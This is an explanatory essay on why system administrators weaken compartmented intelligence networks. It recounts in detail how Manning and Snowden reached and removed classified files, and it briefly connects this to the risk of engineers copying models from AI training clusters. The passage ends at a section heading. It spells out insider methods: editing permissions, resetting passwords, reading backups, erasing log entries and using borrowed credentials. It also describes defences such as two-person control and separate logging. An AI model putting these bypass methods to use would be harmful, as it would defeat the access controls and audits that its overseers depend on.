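# System administrators as the weak point of compartmented intelligence networks, and what follows for AI training clusters

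## What is a compartmented network, and why can its administrators see across it?

A compartmented network is a computer network that holds separate sets of secrets and lets each user open only the sets an official has authorised them to see. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use such networks so that one spy or careless employee can expose only part of what the organisation knows. But administrators need rights that ordinary users lack in order to configure, maintain and operate the systems, and those rights often let them open files from every set, including sets they aren't authorised to see.

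Computer scientists working for the Pentagon had described this weakness by 1970, but it became famous in 2013, when Edward Snowden, who had worked as an administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's files. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with no administrator's rights, had passed a comparable range of material from a military network to WikiLeaks, so people without those rights can also reach too much. Companies that train AI models now have a version of the same problem, because the engineers who run a training cluster (the linked processors and storage used for training) may be able to copy the model itself.

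### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that the government may trust a person with secrets up to a given level. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a Pentagon task force report, described a clearance as necessary but not sufficient for seeing a secret. The holder also needs a need-to-know, which Ware defined as an administrative act certifying that a particular person needs particular information for their assigned work. A person with both may see the secret.

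A compartment is a set of secrets that people may see only if an official has specifically admitted them to it, however high their clearance. Ware's example was nuclear information, which the government entrusted to the Atomic Energy Commission and marked with the letter Q at all three levels of classification.

Suppose an agency employs two analysts, both cleared to Top Secret. The first reads reports from a human source inside a foreign ministry, which the agency keeps in a compartment called ALDER. The second reads intercepted signals from missile tests, which are kept in a compartment called BIRCH. Even if they share an office and a boss, neither may open the other's files, because neither needs them. If the BIRCH analyst turns out to be working for a foreign service, the source in the ministry is still safe. The agency also has a short list of suspects when something from ALDER leaks.

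When files were on paper, the agency could enforce this with two safes and two combinations. Early computer centres did much the same by keeping everyone without the right clearance out of the building. That stopped working in the 1960s, when defence installations began to buy machines that served many people at once from distant terminals. Ware foresaw users ranging from the uncleared to the most highly cleared all working on one system at the same time, which meant that software would have to keep them separate.

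### One file request, step by step

To open a report, the ALDER analyst first types her name and proves that it is hers with a password or a smart card. The system then ties everything she does to one account.

Her word processor then requests the file from the operating system, because it cannot read the disk directly. Disk access requires the computer's processor to be in a privileged state, and only the core of the operating system, which the older literature calls the supervisor, runs in that state. Her program can enter the supervisor only at fixed points, so every request passes through code that she cannot change.

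The supervisor looks up what it holds about her account and what it holds about the file. On a system built for classified work, the comparison takes a fixed form. She may read the file only if

level(user) ≥ level(file), and compartments(user) ⊇ compartments(file),

where the second condition means that her compartments include every compartment marked on the file. Her account carries Top Secret and {ALDER}. A Secret report marked {ALDER} passes on both counts. A Secret report marked {BIRCH} passes on level and fails on compartment. Many systems add an access control list, a list of the accounts that may open that one file, which is how need-to-know works inside a compartment: she may belong to ALDER and still have no business with the source's real name.

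If the comparison succeeds, the file opens; otherwise she gets an error message. Either way, a well-run system logs the date and time, the account, the kind of request and the result.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder pictured this arrangement as a wall with one door around each thing worth protecting. A guard at the door compares something he knows with something the visitor has. The protection works only while there is no second door and nobody has tampered with what the guard knows. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore insisted that a system check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Administrators do much of their work during those periods.

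### Where an administrator can step around the check

Ordinary user access is whatever an account can read without administrative rights, and privileged access is anything beyond that. When the Department of Defense Inspector General audited the NSA in 2016, it used the NSA's own definition of privileged access, which was access at a higher level than normal processes and operations require. An administrator at the imaginary agency might belong to neither ALDER nor BIRCH but run the file server that stores both. This person can get past the guard in several ways, all of which look like routine work.

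The simplest method is to change the permissions. The administrator adds an account to the list for ALDER, reads what is there, and removes the account again. The software check works as designed, but the list it consults is wrong for ten minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that checking the list for file X is not enough to tell whether a user called O'Hara can read the file. One also has to check whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may change it, and so on upwards. An ordinary analyst can't make any of these changes, but the administrator of a typical server can make one within a few steps.

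Administrators can also reset passwords, because people forget them. An administrator who sets a new password on the ALDER analyst's account can log in as her, and the log will record everything the administrator does under her name. This is riskier, because she will find the next morning that her old password no longer works. A smart card makes impersonating her harder, unless the administrator also issues the cards.

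An administrator can also bypass the guard altogether. Only the server's own operating system enforces its permissions and labels, so someone who attaches the disk to another machine, or starts the server from different software, can read the files with no check at all. Backups are easier still, because a backup program has to read every file to copy it, and the tape or disk it produces holds ALDER and BIRCH together. Ware noted that a person could steal removable storage, or take it away just long enough to copy it.

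The log is also a file, so an administrator who can write to it can delete the line that records the visit. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical, for much this reason, of plans to rely on detecting a theft afterwards. A clever intruder on a computer can put everything back, including the internal record of the tampering, whereas a forced filing cabinet stays visibly damaged. The usual answer is to send each log entry immediately to a second machine that somebody else runs, which helps only if the first administrator has no rights there.

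Administrators differ in how many of these operations they can perform. In a large organisation, one may run the mail system, another the databases and a third the network cables, and the third may have no practical way to open a document. The title "administrator" is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. The danger from a particular account depends on which of these operations it permits, and on which machines.

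Encryption sometimes stops administrators from reading the files they manage. It scrambles a file so that only someone with the secret key can read it. If only the ALDER analysts hold the ALDER key, on cards they carry with them, an administrator who copies the backup cannot read it. But a very common arrangement is to encrypt the whole disk with a key that the server loads when it starts. This protects the files from a burglar who steals the disk, but not from the administrator of the running server, who sees them after the server has unscrambled them. Administrators can also read the files if they run the machine that stores the keys, or if they can recover a lost key for a user, a service most organisations want.

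Even if the encryption keys are held elsewhere, the analyst has to decrypt a report to read it, and an administrator who controls her workstation can install a program that copies it at that moment. Encryption is still worth having because it can keep the people who run the storage from reading the files, but it doesn't stop those who manage the keys or the machines on which users open the files.

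### The early warnings

Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force behind the report. The group began work in October 1967 under the Advanced Research Projects Agency, with members from the NSA, the CIA, universities and contractors. The Pentagon kept the report classified as Confidential until 1975, and RAND reissued it for a wider public in 1979.

One drawing in Ware's report maps the weak points of a shared computer, and three of them are employees. The operator could replace the supervisor, the program that checks access, and could reveal how the protections worked. The systems programmer could disable protective features or build in hidden ways of entry. Ware explained elsewhere in the report that programmers create such entry points during development to make later changes easier, and mean to close them before the system goes into use. The maintenance man could disable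 protective hardware or run stand-alone utility programs, which bypass the operating system's checks because they run without it. Apart from the job titles, most of the list still applies.

To reduce the risk, Ware wanted the number of system personnel kept to a minimum. As a general approach, he also wanted each of them to have the clearance and need-to-know for everything on the machine. The task force accepted that operators could see everything, and reasoned that they should therefore be people who were allowed to. That is sensible enough for one computer with a handful of operators. On a network with hundreds of compartments, it creates a small group entitled to know everything, which compartments exist to prevent.

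Ware did allow alternatives, and the report outlined most of what agencies would try after 2013. An agency could divide up its system personnel's access, for example by denying operators and administrators the keys to the inside of the hardware. It could use two-man teams, each with only partial access. It could erase or remove the secret material before letting in a repairman it could not clear. The report also called for automatic logging of what operators, maintenance staff and the security officer did on the live system, just as for any other user. The security officer could grant access to others, but this power was to give him no access himself, and the system administrator would set his limits separately.

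The memorandum that accompanied the original printing of the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) stated that software safeguards alone were not sufficient. But the task force believed that the technology of the day could provide acceptable resistance to "internal subversion" if all the users were cleared, the terminals were physically protected and the lines between them were secure. Manning and Snowden both met these conditions, as cleared people working at protected terminals on closed networks, but the systems they used did not provide that resistance.

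Five years later Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computer protection, two of which bear directly on administrators. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the rights needed for the job. They gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. Their main reason was that a mistake does less damage when it is made from an account with few rights. They added that limiting privileges leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

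Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is better than a lock with one, because if different people hold the keys, no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people each give the correct command. Two-person control applies the idea to staff by requiring two authorised people for a given action or entry. An administrator account that can do anything on its own authority violates both principles. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, so they took a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to examine the design more closely.

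The US government turned part of this into a formal standard. In August 1983 the Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, and in December 1985 it adopted a slightly revised version as a department standard. The book graded computer systems from D, the lowest, through classes such as C2 and B1 up to A1. *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989) explains the requirements for administration. From class B2 upwards, a system had to support separate functions for the operator, who runs it day to day, and the administrator, who sets it up and controls it. From B3 it also had to separate the administrative functions that affect security from those that do not, and to record every action of the security staff. Gligor recommended going further and dividing the work among a security administrator, a system programmer,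 an auditor, an account administrator and the operators, so that the person who creates accounts has no control over the log that records their creation.

This separation had two large limits. First, Gligor wrote that its main purpose was to contain untrusted or faulty code running with an administrator's rights. He claimed only "some protection" against a malicious administrator, whose damage would be confined to the privileges of their role. Second, the separation was required only from class B2 upward. A system could reach B1, the class at which labels and the level-and-compartment rule became compulsory for users, and still have one administrator with power over everything. The National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, published this guide to dividing administrators' powers twenty-four years before Snowden took his files from the agency.

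### The push to share after 2001

Keeping compartments separate takes staff and time, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 agencies came under political pressure to share more with each other. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had held related pieces of information and failed to put them together. It criticised their "need-to-know" culture and called for one based on a need to share. The criticism had some force, because need-to-know depends on somebody judging in advance who will need a document, and an analyst who has never heard of a report cannot ask for it. Later in 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the president to set up an "information sharing environment" for intelligence on terrorism.

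Compartments survived for the most sensitive sources, but more people gained access to more databases of less sensitive material. This let ordinary users read more but changed administrators' access much less, because they could already reach most of what their machines held. It also meant that a dishonest user or administrator could find more in one place.

### Three ways to reach too much, and the need to get it out

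Someone who reads more than their task requires may have used only ordinary user access. Suppose the imaginary agency, to encourage sharing, puts summaries from ALDER and BIRCH into a folder that every Top Secret analyst can open. An analyst who reads the whole folder has bypassed no control, because the permissions allowed it. Manning's case was of this kind. Taking rights away from administrators would not help. The remedy is narrower user permissions, or an alarm when someone reads a thousand reports in an afternoon.

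An administrator can use privileged access to bypass the check by one of the methods described above. Having fewer administrators, dividing their powers or requiring a second person does help against this. A person can also get in with someone else's password, either stolen or lent by a colleague as a favour. The software then applies the rules correctly but to the wrong person, so the natural defence is stronger proof of identity. These routes can overlap. For example, an administrator can use privileged access to reset someone's password and then work under that person's name.

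Someone who can read a file on a closed network still has to get it out by printing it, photographing the screen, finding a connection to the outside or copying it onto a disc or memory stick. Agencies try to restrict copying onto discs and memory sticks to data transfer agents, whom the Department of Defense Inspector General described as designated staff with an authorising officer's approval to use removable media to move data to or from an information system. Administrators often have a legitimate reason to want that approval, because software updates have to be brought onto a closed network. An administrator who has it can reach the files and carry them out of the building.

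## Was Chelsea Manning an administrator, and how did she reach so much?

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst (specialty 35F), not an administrator, and accounts that give her a role in running the network are mistaken. She had ordinary user access to SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret. Between late December 2009 and early May 2010 she used it to copy more than 700,000 records. She sent nearly all of them to WikiLeaks.

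Manning was not an administrator. She worked in the brigade's intelligence section, the S2, while a different section, the S6, operated the shared drive on which the analysts kept their files. She is easy to mistake for an administrator because she was unusually good with computers. Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013) reported the testimony of Jihrleah Showman, who had supervised her in Iraq. Showman said that Manning had installed a chat program for Showman without authority, and had once boasted that she could always get through government passwords.

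The prosecution's evidence suggests that Manning lacked an administrator's rights. *Transcript*, by the journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013), records the opening statement at the court-martial, in which Captain Joe Morrow described an online chat from March 2010. In it, Manning asked a contact, whom prosecutors identified as the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, for help cracking a scrambled password. Morrow linked the password to the administrator account on her SIPRNet computer and said the two were looking for a way to browse the network anonymously. Someone who already had access to that account would not have needed to crack its password. Morrow described only an attempt, and Manning did not need the password to reach the large collections she copied.

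### The room where she worked

Much of the detail comes from *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013), the 34-page account of her actions that Manning gave the judge in support of her guilty plea to some of the charges. Her defence counsel released a redacted copy (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). As a defendant, Manning had reasons to present herself well, and prosecutors disputed her motives and her dates. They said she first leaked material in late November 2009, not in February 2010 as she stated. However, the forensic evidence and her colleagues' testimony largely support her account of which files she could open and how she copied them.

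Manning arrived in Iraq in the autumn of 2009 with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. She worked in a secure room for handling intelligence at Forward Operating Base Hammer, east of Baghdad. As an all-source analyst, she combined reports from informants, patrols and databases into maps, charts and predictions for the brigade's commanders. She had two SIPRNet laptops, which investigators called .22 and .40 after the last part of their network addresses, and she shared .40 with another soldier. A separate laptop in the room connected to the military's unclassified network.

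Discipline in the room was loose. According to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* (2011), analysts loaded SIPRNet with music, films and games from Iraqi street markets, and played the games on the machines they used for classified work. Manning's supervising officer, Captain Casey Fulton, told the pretrial hearing that there were too few supervisors to watch everyone every second. Chief Warrant Officer Kyle Balonek, who also worked there, said that soldiers kept their entertainment on the shared drive. Frontline could not tell from his testimony whether the rules in Iraq allowed this, but the rules at the brigade's home base prohibited it. The Defense Department disciplined fifteen military staff over the affair.

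### What she copied

Four collections made up almost all of the leak.

| Collection | Contents | Records | When she copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq incident database | Reports of attacks, casualties and other events | More than 380,000 | Late December 2009 to early January 2010 |
| Afghanistan incident database | The same, for Afghanistan | More than 90,000 | Late December 2009 to early January 2010 |
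| Guantánamo detainee files | A background memorandum on each prisoner | More than 750 | 5 to 7 March 2010 |
| Net-Centric Diplomacy | State Department cables, the written reports that embassies and Washington send each other | 251,287 | 28 March to 9 April 2010 |

The first two figures come from the criminal charges and the other two from the prosecution's opening statement. The cable figure is the number WikiLeaks published. The figures add up to about 722,000, which fits the prosecution's total.

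The incident reports came from the Combined Information Data Network Exchange, in which American units in both wars recorded what happened to them. When a patrol hit a roadside bomb, for example, it radioed its headquarters, a junior soldier typed up the event, and each higher level of command could correct or add to the report. Thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used the system. Manning told the court that as an analyst she had "unlimited access" to both the Iraq and Afghanistan databases, although her brigade was responsible for only part of Iraq. She had both partly because the Army had first planned to send the brigade to Afghanistan, and she had worked with the Afghan reports to prepare.

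The Guantánamo files had even less to do with eastern Baghdad. They were memoranda to the commander of US Southern Command, summarising what the military knew about each prisoner. Manning came across them in 2009 and went back to them in March 2010. Morrow said that Manning downloaded about 400 by hand on 5 March, then used a program two days later to download the whole set.

She also took smaller items, including a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Her colleagues had already been watching the video on the shared drive and arguing about it. She copied a folder of 334 files about an American airstrike on the Afghan village of Garani from a server belonging to US Central Command. The video of that airstrike had its own password, whereas most of what she took needed no further password once she had logged in. Army investigators had to travel to Central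 Command to collect the airstrike video. WikiLeaks announced in January 2010 that it held an encrypted video, which prosecutors took to be this one, but it never published the Garani footage.

None of the leaked material was classified above Secret, as O'Brien's *Witness* (2011) pointed out in a list of the charged items, and some of it was unclassified. This explains much of her reach, because under the level-and-compartment rule, a file with no compartment marking is open to anyone whose clearance is high enough. SIPRNet's owners could still have limited some databases to particular people, but for the collections Manning copied, they had mostly decided that a SIPRNet account was enough.

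### How diplomatic cables came to be on a military network

The cables are the clearest example of how that decision came about. Charlie Wisecarver, a former chief technology officer of the State Department, explained their history at the trial, according to Courthouse News. After the September 2001 attacks, the Defense Department led a programme to distribute State Department reporting more widely, as part of the wider push to share information. The programme started in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and in 2006 became Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database that soldiers could search over SIPRNet.

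The State Department used captions to choose which cables went into the database. A cable with the caption SIPDIS, for SIPRNet distribution, went in. Other captions restricted a cable's circulation, and the tightest, NODIS, kept it to named recipients. According to department guidance that Manning found on its public website, a SIPDIS cable could not also carry a caption that limited its distribution. Staff therefore decided need-to-know once, for the entire network, when they captioned a cable, and the system did not check it again when somebody opened the cable. In February 2010 Manning, an analyst in Baghdad, read a report from the embassy in Reykjavik about Iceland's bank debts and sent it to WikiLeaks, which published it within hours.

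Nobody at the trial could say how many people had the same access. Wisecarver knew of 20,000 people in the State Department alone. The defence claimed at least a million across the government, a figure he could not confirm.

The database seems to have had no password of its own. In O'Brien's *Transcript* of a June 2012 hearing, Marguerite Coffey, who had led the State Department's security review after the leak, told the defence she was not aware of any password or similar requirement for SIPRNet users. Witnesses at the earlier pretrial hearing had said that no such requirement existed and that no rule prohibited downloading cables.

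In late December 2009 an officer in Manning's section emailed her and the other analysts a link to the cable database and told them to use the cables in their work. He later said he had thought the cables might help them analyse threats in Iraq. Gerald Mundy, who examined the State Department's firewall logs for the case, found no evidence that Manning had used any tool to defeat the firewall.

### How the files left the building

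To copy the Guantánamo files and the cables, Manning used Wget, a free program that downloads files from web servers automatically. She downloaded Wget on the unclassified laptop, moved it to her SIPRNet machine on a disc, and left it running in the background while she did her ordinary work. Morrow put the rate at 25,000 cables a day. David Shaver, the Army's forensic examiner, counted more than 149,000 connections to the server in one day, and told the judge that a person making that many without software would be "clicking a lot". Edward Snowden later used similar tools at the NSA.

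Manning then had to get the files off a closed network. According to O'Brien's *Transcript* of the December 2011 pretrial hearing, Shaver testified that the USB ports on both of Manning's SIPRNet laptops were disabled, so a memory stick would not have worked. But both laptops had a drive that could write discs and a commercial program for burning them.

Heat and dust made the unit's computers crash, and the connection to SIPRNet was slow and often failed, so analysts needed their own copies of the data to keep working. Manning said that the Army had trained her to make backups, and that she kept them on paper, on her laptops, on the shared drive and on rewritable discs. Balonek confirmed that other analysts also copied classified files to discs for this reason.

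By Manning's account, the largest part of the leak began as a disc she made for her section. She exported the incident reports a month at a time, compressed them to fit on one disc, labelled it and left it in the conference room for anyone in the section to use. She said she decided only later to publish them. On 8 January 2010 she put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform, took it to her living quarters at the end of her shift, copied it to her personal laptop, and returned it at the start of a later shift. The other collections went out on discs too. Her roommate testified that nobody had told him he couldn't keep discs in their quarters, so a disc in a soldier's room would not have looked odd.

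Computers had recorded much of this. Logs from Intelink, the search engine on SIPRNet, covered her whole deployment and included more than 100 searches for WikiLeaks, the first on 1 December 2009. The State Department's firewall had logged the connections to the cable database, and Central Command's server had logged the 334 files. But the case against her started when Adrian Lamo, a man she had confided in online, reported her to the authorities, and the logs served as evidence afterwards. She had already lost her SIPRNet access for an unrelated reason, when her unit removed her from the secure room in May 2010 after an altercation.

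### Was gathering data part of her job?

The defence argued that Manning's searching was part of her job. At the pretrial hearing, one of her lawyers got Shaver to agree that data mining is a key task for an intelligence analyst and that Wget is a tool for it. Shaver also conceded that he had not checked whether other computers in the room had the program. Manning said her superiors expected her to look "anywhere and everywhere" for information. Balonek was the most useful witness on this point, because he had been her colleague and the prosecution had called him. The judge asked him whether any rule prohibited an analyst from browsing SIPRNet in idle hours, and he said no.

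Prosecutors answered that much of what she looked for had no logical connection to her work. Her supervisors saw no professional reason for her searches about WikiLeaks. The prosecution also relied on the acceptable-use policy she had agreed to in order to use the network. According to the Army appeals court's opinion, republished by FindLaw, she promised to use SIPRNet only for authorised purposes, to protect classified information and not to add unauthorised software. Adding Wget broke the last of these promises, and Morrow argued that the program also bypassed the normal process of clicking on a cable, opening it and saving it.

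This became a legal dispute about whether she had "exceeded authorized access" to a computer, an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Her lawyers argued that she was entitled to see every document and that downloading them quickly did not change that. The judge convicted her anyway, and the appeals court upheld the conviction on 31 May 2018 (Knight Institute, *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning*, 2018). The Courage Foundation, which campaigned for her, reports in *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning's appeal* that the court rejected the argument about authorised access along with nearly all the others.

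Both sides agreed that SIPRNet let her open most of these files and that she broke promises she had made on a form. For someone designing a network, that matters more than who won. The defence's version is more worrying for security. If analysts routinely copied whole databases to disc, an alarm for large downloads would also have gone off for legitimate backups. On her account, the download of the incident reports was a legitimate backup when she made it, and it became theft when she put the disc in her pocket, which no software on SIPRNet could have detected. The cables are a better case for monitoring, because hundreds of thousands of automated requests to another department's server are hard to explain as a backup in case of a power cut in Baghdad.

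### What changed between 2010 and 2012

The State Department reacted first, by withdrawing Net-Centric Diplomacy from SIPRNet. Coffey testified that the withdrawal came before her team first met in late November 2010, and that the database was then available only on JWICS, a separate network for more highly classified intelligence. Redesigning the database took much longer. Recommendation *AUD-IT-12-44-01*, from the department's inspector general, called for improvements so that users could access only the cables their duties required. In September 2012 the deputy inspector general still described progress on the database's weaknesses as "very slow".

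The White House meanwhile set up a committee of several agencies to review how the government handled classified information (White House, *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*, 2011). The review led to a presidential order on 7 October 2011. *Executive Order 13587* (Obama, 2011) still told agencies to share classified information immediately with authorised users around the world, but securely, and it created a steering committee to oversee both sharing and security. It gave the job of devising technical safeguards to the defense secretary and the director of the NSA (eWeek), whose agency would suffer the next great leak.

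The order also established an Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. An insider-threat programme looks for warning signs among people who already have access by combining what security officers know about them with records of what they do on the network. This addressed a failure in Manning's case, where the records existed but did not lead anyone to her in time.

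Removable media was the first of five areas in which the White House claimed significant progress. *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, an article from the military's news service, DVIDS, mentions limits on how many users were allowed to use such media. eWeek wrote in December 2011 that new rules required two people to authorise any download of data, but did not say which agencies had implemented them.

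It is only partly clear how much of this had reached the NSA's site in Hawaii, where Snowden started work in 2012. The 2011 announcements describe progress across departments and agencies, so they don't show what any one site had installed. The president did not issue the task force's minimum standards until November 2012. Officials told Reuters in October 2013 that the NSA had not installed its newest software for detecting insiders at the Hawaii site before Snowden worked there, because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. So at least one important measure was missing in 2012, and it is uncertain whether the limits on removable media were in force there.

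The reforms also did little about administrators. The measures that officials described in 2011 were mainly aimed at users like Manning, who could read too much and copy it to a disc. Cutting the number of people allowed to use removable media helps less against administrators, who often need that permission. A two-person rule for downloads would have covered administrators if agencies had enforced it, and so would monitoring software that administrators could not switch off. The NSA did not begin Secure the Net, a programme of 40 security initiatives that included limits on privileged access, until June 2013, after Snowden had left with the files.

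## How did Edward Snowden reach and remove NSA files?

Snowden's clearance, which thousands of other people at the NSA also held, let him read most of the files he took. He reached a smaller share using an administrator's privileges or his colleagues' credentials. His job as an administrator also gave him a reason to copy documents in bulk and a desk from which he could remove them. According to the official account, he began downloading files in July 2012, ten months before he flew to Hong Kong.

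### The House review and its limits

The fullest public account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures*. The committee released a short summary in September 2016 and a declassified version of the full text that December. Its staff spent two years on the review, requested hundreds of documents from the intelligence agencies and visited Snowden's last two workplaces in Hawaii.

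The review's investigators did not interview Snowden, or anyone else the Justice Department had identified as a possible trial witness, because they did not want to disturb a prosecution. Instead of interviewing his NSA co-workers and supervisors, they questioned officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Anything the review attributes to a colleague therefore comes from an official's reading of an interviewer's report.

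The committee was also openly hostile to Snowden, and some of its claims about his life look wrong. The committee wrote in its summary that Snowden left Army training with shin splints, relying on an NSA security official, and that he never earned a high-school equivalency diploma. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received NSA documents from Snowden, disputed both claims in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, where he declared his own interest. Gellman had seen Army papers that diagnosed stress fractures in both legs, and a Maryland test report that showed Snowden had passed.

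Its staff drew mainly on NSA documents for the technical sequence, including a 2014 paper on Snowden's methods based on the agency's forensic work. The technical account is more reliable than the biography, and critics have disputed less of it. But the NSA had reason to play down its own embarrassments, and, as The Intercept noted, much of the explanation of how Snowden took the files remains secret.

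### An administrator at Dell

Snowden had worked for Dell on NSA contracts for most of the time since 2009. At the end of March 2012 he moved to Hawaii to work as a field systems administrator for the agency. Most of the NSA's staff there had recently moved to a new building, but he and other support workers stayed in the Kunia "tunnel", an underground site from the Second World War.

Part of Snowden's job was to move large numbers of files between servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, explained the purpose to the radio reporter David Welna, who reported in *NSA Implementing Fix to Prevent Snowden Security Breach* that Snowden's task was to move documents from a general Top Secret area to one that required further authorisation. Anderson said elsewhere that the NSA would then tag the documents, which would make it easier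 to track who read and shared them. Snowden was therefore helping the agency begin to apply need-to-know more strictly to its shared files.

In June 2012, Snowden installed a software patch that crashed a group of servers supporting NSA field sites, cutting several sites off from the network. For network security, the crash matters more than the angry emails that followed, which the House Intelligence Committee emphasized as a clue to his motives. The crash showed that a contractor in Hawaii could change machines that other sites depended on. A senior manager had to email a list of administrators to find out who had installed the patch.

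### Bulk downloading from July 2012

The committee dated the start of Snowden's unauthorised mass downloading to 12 July 2012. He used two programs, DownThemAll and Wget, which were already available on the NSA's classified networks for administrators, who needed them to copy many files over slow or unstable connections. Manning, by contrast, had put Wget on her machine herself.

Snowden gave the programs lists of web addresses. When a set of internal pages was numbered in order, he wrote a short script to generate the addresses and collect every page. The files came from NSANet, the agency's internal network, and from JWICS, the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share.

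Snowden could do most of this with ordinary user access. Two officials told NPR (2013) that the documents he leaked, including memoranda, slides, reports and court orders, had all been in a file-sharing area on the NSA's intranet. The agency had put them there so that analysts could read and discuss them, in line with the push to share intelligence after 2001. Anyone with a Top Secret clearance and access to "sensitive compartmented information" (TS/SCI) could open the area. According to Time's summary of New York Times reporting, officials said the NSA had "compartmented" relatively little of its information. An automated program could therefore follow links from page to page with few barriers. The shared area had much the same weakness as SIPRNet, at a higher level of classification.

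Snowden disputes what the July date means. According to *Working Thread*, a page-by-page critique of the House review on the national security blog emptywheel, he has said that he was transferring documents as part of his job and used Wget to bring files from Maryland to Hawaii. The date alone can't settle this, because he could have used Wget to make the same copies for his job or for a leak. His intention is clearer by early December 2012, when he first tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald and asked for an encryption key so he could send documents securely.

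### Colleagues' network drives

Snowden next searched other employees' personal network drives, the storage each person has on a central server. Permissions on a personal drive normally keep other users out, so he was plainly using privileged access. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that these searches went beyond the access his job required. The number of drives he searched is still secret.

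Snowden copied documents that interested him, and some of his searches had little to do with surveillance. He had applied for a job at the NSA itself, and he looked for personnel files and hiring papers on the drives of people involved in the decision.

The committee also said that Snowden found an entrance test for the NSA's hacking unit, with its answers, among the files he had taken, and that he used the answers to pass the test in September 2012. The committee's source was a magazine interview with Rick Ledgett, an NSA deputy director. Gellman found the story hard to believe, because the military routinely gives the same exam to new recruits and Snowden was a certified engineer with years of experience. The interview is weak evidence, since the NSA's own records could presumably confirm the claim.

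### Borrowed credentials

The committee wrote that Snowden used other people's credentials to reach files he could not open with his own clearance or privileges, and that he asked several co-workers for those credentials.

The best-documented case comes from a February 2014 NSA memo to Congress, described in MPR News' *NSA*. A civilian employee told the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, an electronic key that proves a user's identity to the network. When the employee typed in the certificate's password, Snowden captured it without his knowledge and gained still more access. The NSA revoked the man's clearance, and he resigned before it could dismiss him. A member of the military and a contractor also lost access to NSA data, but the agency did not tell Congress what they had done.

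Press reports had already given a much larger number. In November 2013 Reuters cited an unnamed source who said the NSA had removed "a handful" of Snowden's colleagues from their posts for giving him their passwords, according to ABA Journal's *Snowden accessed some classified US info by persuading NSA coworkers*. Another unnamed source thought he might have persuaded up to 25 people. He supposedly told them he needed the passwords for his work as an administrator. In January 2014 Snowden called the Reuters report "simply wrong". "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers," he said, according to ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014).

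The figure of 25 comes from one anonymous source, who offered it only as a possibility. The House committee, which had two more years and the NSA's cooperation, wrote "several". Snowden's remark about an army would be consistent with that. But he also said he never stole any passwords, which the employee's statement to the FBI directly contradicts. That employee was in serious trouble and had a reason to say he had been deceived. The memo also oddly describes Snowden as previously denied access to NSANet, although he worked on the NSA's network every day. He probably used at least one colleague's credentials, but no court has tested the evidence about how he got them.

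Talking Points Memo's *Edward Snowden Impersonated NSA Officials To Access Some Docs* relayed an August 2013 NBC News report in which an anonymous official said that Snowden had used the user profiles of top NSA officials to open the most sensitive documents. Those officials supposedly held clearances higher than his own "top secret", but Top Secret is the highest level, so this must mean that they had access to more compartments. Intelligence officials also told NBC that he could create and modify user profiles, which would have made impersonation possible.

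The published parts of the House review contain no finding that Snowden impersonated senior officials, although the committee had a strong incentive to include one. Such a finding may be redacted, or NBC's sources may have been describing the borrowed credentials.

### The workstation that let the files out

Snowden first saved the files he gathered to his personal network drive. They were now off their original servers but still inside the NSA's network, and he had to find a way to get them out.

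In late August 2012, Snowden asked for a "thin-on-thick" computer. The NSA's Hawaii site was replacing ordinary desktop machines, known as thick clients, with thin clients, which are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to a central server that holds the user's programs and files. The site had recently bought many ordinary desktops and did not want to waste them, so it used some as thin-on-thick machines. These are full computers that only run a virtual computer from the server. Snowden needed no special approval to get one because they were already common there.

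The committee wrote that this arrangement "opened up a loophole", but redactions hide most of the explanation. According to the visible text, Snowden knew that the NSA logged everything users did on thick clients while the machines were connected to the network. If logging stopped when a machine was disconnected, copying files then would have left no record, but the visible text does not confirm this inference. The footnotes cite an NSA paper called "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive", which emptywheel took to mean that Snowden's computer had a working disc drive and USB port.

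On either interpretation, Snowden probably carried the files out on removable media. The committee believed that a two-person rule for transfers to such media would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. In 2013, officials declined to tell NPR how the files left the building.

Snowden's permissions for removable media are less clear. According to Nextgov's *How Snowden exploited NSA IT security gaps*, one intelligence official told NBC News that Snowden was authorised to move information across the "air gap", the physical separation between the NSA's network and the internet. The committee confirmed only that he could transfer large quantities of data within the network, and that he had no authority to remove it from the network for disclosure. Neither account settles whether the NSA had formally made him a data transfer agent.

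### The analyst job and the return trips

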